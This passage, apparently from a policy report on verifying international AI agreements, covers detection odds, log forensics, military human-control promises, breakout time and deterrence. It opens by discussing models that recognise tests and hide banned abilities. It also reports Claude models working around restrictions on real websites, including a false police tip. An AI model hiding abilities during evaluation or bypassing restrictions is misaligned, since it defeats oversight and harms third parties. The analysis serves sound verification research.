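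Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a banned ability, and its tests would reveal it nine times in ten. A clean result would lower the chance to 9 per cent, by the formula given earlier for an empty search. Now suppose there is also an 80 per cent chance that the model recognises the tests and hides the ability. The tests would then reveal it only 18 per cent of the time, and a clean result would leave the chance at 45 per cent. Repeating the tests would add little, because a model that recognises one would probably recognise the others.

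Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, or search the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test. But reading a model's internals is not yet reliable enough to convince a rival state. A developer that wanted to pass could also train its model to recognise the official tests. To prevent this, the testers would need to keep their methods secret from the developer while persuading it that the tests were fair.

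### Investigating what an AI system did

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during evaluations and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

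In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. It took two months for anyone to detect and report the action, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic was running its own model and had no treaty violation to hide. A foreign inspectorate would normally start with less information and would have to wait for someone to notice a problem.

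AI misuse leaves no chemical residue like the chloride in a rusty cylinder, so investigators would depend mainly on logs. The company running the model may have a record of instructions and actions, and the victim's computers may have recorded network addresses and commands. Anyone who controls a log can usually edit or delete it, so the two sets of records are most useful when investigators can compare them. If a company deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators who arrived two months after the misuse would be too late to see them.

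An agreement could set a minimum period for keeping logs and require operators to send hashes of them to an outside body every day. Investigators still would not know whether a log was accurate when the operator made it, or whether the operator had run another model without logging it.

Much of the OPCW's procedure would apply to AI investigations. Investigators could hash a copy of the evidence when they received it and record every transfer. Two laboratories could then separately run the suspected model on the logged instructions and see whether its actions resembled the recorded ones. Because models often respond differently to the same instruction, the laboratories would need many runs. They should also receive control cases produced by a person or another model, to measure how often they blame the wrong system.

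Even a good match would identify only the model, not who ran it. In Syria, knowing that chlorine had come from a cylinder did not identify the attacker. Investigators relied heavily on the fact that opposition forces had no manned aircraft. They could not rule out suspects in a similar way for an open-weight model, which any government, company or criminal can download. An attacker could also choose a rival's model to shift suspicion. Investigators would need financial records, intercepted messages or a witness to establish who had run the model.

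If the attacker used a closed model through a company's service, the company might have payment details and a complete log. The investigation would then depend on whether the company and its government cooperated.

### Promises of human control over weapons

Counting chips was never a promising way to verify limits on AI in weapons. The software that guides a small drone can run on a cheap processor, and an army can train it on far less hardware than a frontier model needs. Better algorithms and training spread across many sites therefore make limits on this part of military AI only slightly harder to verify.

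*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but that neither government has explained how this will work. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

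To verify the new promise, the governments would first have to define what counts as a major decision and how much a human must do. An officer who approved 600 targets in a ten-hour shift would have one minute for each. That might satisfy a rule that a human must be involved, even if the officer almost always accepted the computer's suggestion.

They would also have to agree on evidence.

| Possible evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
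|---|---|---|
| Published orders and doctrine | Officers have instructions to approve strikes | Secret orders may differ |
| Observation of exercises | Crews can work under the rule | Crews may work differently in war |
| Inspection of weapon software | The weapon needs a human command to fire | An update can remove that requirement |
| Time-stamped approval records | Who approved each strike, and how quickly | Armed forces can omit strikes or invent approvals |

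Hashing approval records when they are created would make later forgery harder. After a complaint about a strike, a neutral investigator could then ask for that strike's records without seeing the rest. But even one strike's records could expose how an army chooses targets, and few governments would hand them over during a war.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors distinguished two similar-looking Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No existing instrument can distinguish between a drone programmed to request permission and one that is not, because the two may be physically identical.

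Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They think the same effort would be enough to make data-centre rules verifiable. A data centre stays in one place and can have permanent monitoring equipment, while a weapon moves, may be used out of reach of any network, and contains secrets that an enemy could use to defeat it.

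Investigators may also be unable to tell, after an attack, whether a weapon chose its target on its own. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, and that these were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone on its own, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. Wreckage can show which drone someone used and perhaps which software it carried, but it may not show whether a person approved the attack.

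The promise is easiest to believe for nuclear weapons, because neither leader would want a computer to start a nuclear war. Armies have a strong motive to cheat with drones, because a drone that must wait for human approval becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link. The temptation to remove that requirement would be greatest during a war, when inspectors would be least able to check.

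## The odds and timing of detection

Arms-control agreements usually aim for timely warning, which means finding a serious violation early enough for the other parties to respond. They rarely aim for certainty, because no government can watch every building, chip and researcher in a rival country. If a secret project takes six months, a moderate chance of finding it within weeks may discourage a government from trying, while certain detection after five years would achieve little.

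### Significant quantities and breakout time

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, makes timely detection its objective, and the agency has quantified it. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for waste. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing. It roughly matches the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

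| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The 2015 nuclear deal applied the same reasoning to the whole of Iran. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which stretched that breakout time to about a year. The extra months gave other governments time to confirm a breakout, agree on sanctions or prepare a military strike. By July 2024, Iran had long abandoned the limits,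 and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks, short enough that a breakout could have started and finished between monthly inspections.

An AI agreement could measure its significant quantity in chip-days, because a violator can use fewer chips for longer. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 2.9 million H100-days, or 290 days on 10,000 chips. If the compute needed for the same capability fell threefold a year, the figure would be about 320,000 H100-days two years later. The agreement would then have to keep lowering its significant quantity, whereas the IAEA has kept its figure for plutonium at eight kilograms for decades.

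Breakout could be very fast at the largest declared sites. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could supply 2.9 million H100-days in under three days. A government that expelled the inspectors from such a site would be caught at once, but could still finish the run before its rivals agreed on a response. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026), a proposal for a deal between the United States and China, includes "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine that each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

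### Combining imperfect methods

Suppose that three methods look for the same hidden project. In a year, satellite and power searches have a 20 per cent chance of finding it, informants 15 per cent, and tracing of chip purchases 10 per cent. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the methods are independent, the project escapes all three with a probability of 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 61 per cent, so the chance of detection is 39 per cent. If the odds stay the same, the chance over two years is

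1 − 0.612² = 63 per cent.

The chance of detecting a project that takes six months is 1 − 0.612^0.5, or 22 per cent. If the verifier needs three months to respond, inspectors have to find the project in its first three months, and the chance falls to only 12 per cent.

The calculation overstates the odds of detection if the methods depend on the same leads. Analysts identified Iran's Natanz site on satellite images after an opposition group had named the area, so the images confirmed a tip but were not a separate chance of finding the site.

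Suppose that all three methods depend on one intelligence source, which has a 25 per cent chance of learning about the project at the start and otherwise never does. With a lead, the methods succeed in a given year 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Each method still has the same overall chance as before, because a quarter of 80 is 20, and so on. But the chance that at least one succeeds in the first year is now

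0.25 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 24 per cent.

Waiting hardly helps when the detection methods share a source, because their chance of finding the project can never exceed 25 per cent. Independent methods would have found it 99 per cent of the time after ten years.

The IAEA tries to avoid this problem by comparing what a state reports, what inspectors find, and what the agency learns elsewhere, such as from scientific papers and news reports. Krawec thinks the system works because of this cross-checking. But the agency reaches its conclusions about each country about once a year, which would be too slow to catch a six-month project.

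Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much investigators miss. Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations of smuggling to China through 2025, and its median estimate of the total is 660,000. Investigators therefore documented a little under half of that estimate, and an indictment often comes long after the chips have arrived.

### How much detection deters a government

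A government may decide not to cheat even if it would probably succeed. Let p be the chance that others detect the violation in time to stop it, G the gain from success, and L the loss if caught, both measured against keeping the agreement. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, if

p > G / (G + L).

If the loss from being caught is twice the gain from success, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. In the example, the 39 per cent chance of detection would deter a year-long project, but the 22 per cent chance would not deter a six-month one.

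A decisive lead in AI, if one is possible, would make G very large. Suppose a government expected a few months' lead to give it lasting military superiority over every rival, and valued that superiority at nine times what it would lose if caught. It would cheat unless the chance of timely detection were above 90 per cent. If it valued that superiority at 99 times the loss, even a 98 per cent chance would not deter it. Governments disagree about whether such a lead is possible, and a verifier has to deter the government most convinced that it is.

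Weak enforcement has a similar effect because it reduces L. In his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a violator fears the response to detection more than detection itself. For example, IAEA samples revealed in 1992 that North Korea had separated plutonium more times than it had declared. This was 14 years before it tested a bomb, but negotiations and sanctions did not stop the programme.

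In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. He assumes that a country which detects a violation responds only by resuming its own programme. In his main example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, and getting caught is worth 1.0, because both countries then go back to racing. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a violation.

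At that level of monitoring, however, 68 per cent of attempts would succeed. Gan's formulas imply that cutting this to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, but the countries in his example would pay for at most 1.7 times as much. An agreement can therefore give both governments a good reason to comply and still fail to protect either from a rival that miscalculates. The values in the example are assumptions, and Gan says he has no evidence to guide some of the most important ones.

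### Shorter projects leave less time

Once a violator has copied a trained model, detecting the project cannot reverse the violation. Daley says that a regime that detects a run only at this point provides information but no warning. Late detection is still useful because other countries can prepare defences or punish the violator, and the fear of punishment may deter other violators. But threats may have less effect on a government that already has the capability it wanted.

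More efficient algorithms shorten a project and shrink the site it needs. The table shows the effect for a violator that has 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents and wants the capability a 10^26 FLOP run provides today. It assumes that the compute needed for that capability falls by two-thirds each year and that the yearly chance of detection stays at the illustrative 39 per cent.

| Start of project | Training time | Chance of detection if the chips are already in place | Chance if the violator first needs nine months to prepare |
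|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 9.5 months | 32% | 53% |
| In 1 year | 3.2 months | 12% | 39% |
| In 2 years | 32 days | 4% | 34% |
| In 3 years | 11 days | 1% | 32% |

The chance of detection depends heavily on how much preparation a violator needs. One that has to buy chips, wire a building and recruit staff can be discovered during the months this takes, however short the training. One that already has working chips, including gaming cards, avoids most of that risk. A violator could also use better algorithms to make the site smaller instead of the training shorter, which would probably reduce the yearly chance of detection to below 39 per cent.

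Gan shows that growth in the number of chips would shorten the warning time even if algorithms did not improve. In his example, compute doubles every six months during the pause, and a country that is six months behind secretly resumes its national programme. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen systems. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. An inspectorate that promised to find violations within a year would therefore be fast enough at first, but a year into the pause it could meet that deadline and still find a violation after the country had caught up.

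As warning time shrinks, the agreement needs more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the lagging country had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

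Gan's clock matters only if briefly overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In his simulation, the original leader still reaches the final milestone first after it resumes work, so a government that cared only about who finished first would gain nothing from cheating.

### How long a secret project might last

There are few published estimates of how long a secret AI project would stay hidden, partly because so much depends on classified capabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining every method.

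The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and the visibility of large data centres, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan. A secret project with all of the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, because progress depends heavily on compute. The plan aims to finish its work before then.

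That estimate is for a project trying to overtake the whole world. It is less reassuring if a project only needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 per cent of them is 300,000, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. backslashN asks whether unmonitored chips may already be enough to be dangerous. A commenter notes that Anthropic's most capable models could have used more, since its statement covers only most of its 2026 models.

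History gives another rough guide.

| Secret programme | Began | Exposed | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, after the treaty | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years |
| Iranian centrifuges | 1987 | 2002 | 15 years |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 1985 | 1995 | 10 years |
| Syrian reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 years |

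Intelligence agencies knew or suspected some of this before the public did. But the list contains only programmes that somebody found, so it probably understates how long such programmes stay secret. All five stayed secret for longer than the nine and a half months in the example above.

Leaks exposed several of these programmes. If each of 300 people independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 78 per cent. With five people, it would be 2.5 per cent. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI workers might also keep secrets better than humans, whom an employer may have to confine and interrogate to prevent leaks.

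### Slowing the research

If warning times are shrinking because algorithms improve, governments could try to slow the improvement. If restrictions cut the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability from threefold to 1.5-fold, a capability that needs 100,000 chips today would need 240 chips after 15 years instead of after 5.5. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban could slow the fall.

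*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests ways to support limits on AI research beyond the interviews and monitoring of researchers in MIRI's draft treaty. World leaders could declare that joining a secret project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. Police could also run sting operations, offering illegal research jobs to see who accepts. Either measure might make it harder for secret projects to recruit. But research needs few chips, and according to the paper, it is harder to detect than the activities that earlier agreements restricted.

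The AI Futures Project would do almost the opposite and make all AI research public. Each country could then see what the other was working on, but anyone with hidden chips would also get useful methods. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements between countries that do not trust each other will become impossible once a university's hardware can train a dangerous system. It suggests that cheap measures could delay that point, but that preventing it might require authoritarian-seeming controls or slower economic growth.

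### Deciding what is adequate

Governments can also accept that some violations will go undetected and decide how much risk to tolerate. In 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union by asking whether the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond.

The 1963 dispute over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year shows how much judgement this involves. The United States had demanded 20 a year in 1960 and lowered that number partly because seismology improved. Suppose, for illustration, that Soviet territory produced 70 ambiguous tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. By the sampling formula used earlier for chemical plants, three random inspections would have had a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have had a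 42 per cent chance. Three inspections would have been too few if it took a one-in-three risk to deter the Soviet Union, but enough if it took only one in six.

Daley expects the same argument over AI. Negotiators would have to choose the smallest secret run they need to detect, the probability of detecting it and the time allowed. He proposes that both sides agree in advance which forms of cheating to test, disclose who pays for the tests, and let others repeat them, so that the remaining doubts are harder for opponents to exploit. An international group of scientists spent two decades on joint trials that shaped the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which companies and scientists could begin before governments agreed on a treaty.

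Calling verification adequate does not improve the odds of detecting violations. A government may reasonably reject odds that were acceptable for underground nuclear tests if a single undetected AI project could cause a catastrophe, because one secret test would rarely have changed the military balance.

### Relying on resilience

Societies can also prepare for dangerous capabilities that an agreement fails to prevent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. They saw AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and expected it to transform society over decades, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. In their view, restricting access to powerful models would be hard to enforce and could make society more fragile.

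Resilience against AI that attacks computer networks might mean repairing software faster and keeping hospitals running when their systems fail. For biological weapons, it might mean detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures work whether the attacker used a huge data centre, a few hidden chips or a downloaded model, and they do not require a rival's consent.

Better defences can also help an agreement by reducing G, the gain from a successful violation. If a government would gain twice as much from a successful violation as it would lose if caught, deterring it takes a 67 per cent chance of detection. If better defences cut the gain to a quarter of that, 33 per cent is enough. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends investing in resilience and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries'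 cooperation.

The case for resilience is strongest when the danger is specific and foreseeable. Some defences, such as vaccines, take years to prepare, so they also depend on warning. It is much less clear how a society could prepare for a rival with a lasting lead in every field at once. People who expect AI to produce such a lead therefore have the strongest reason to keep trying to detect violations early.
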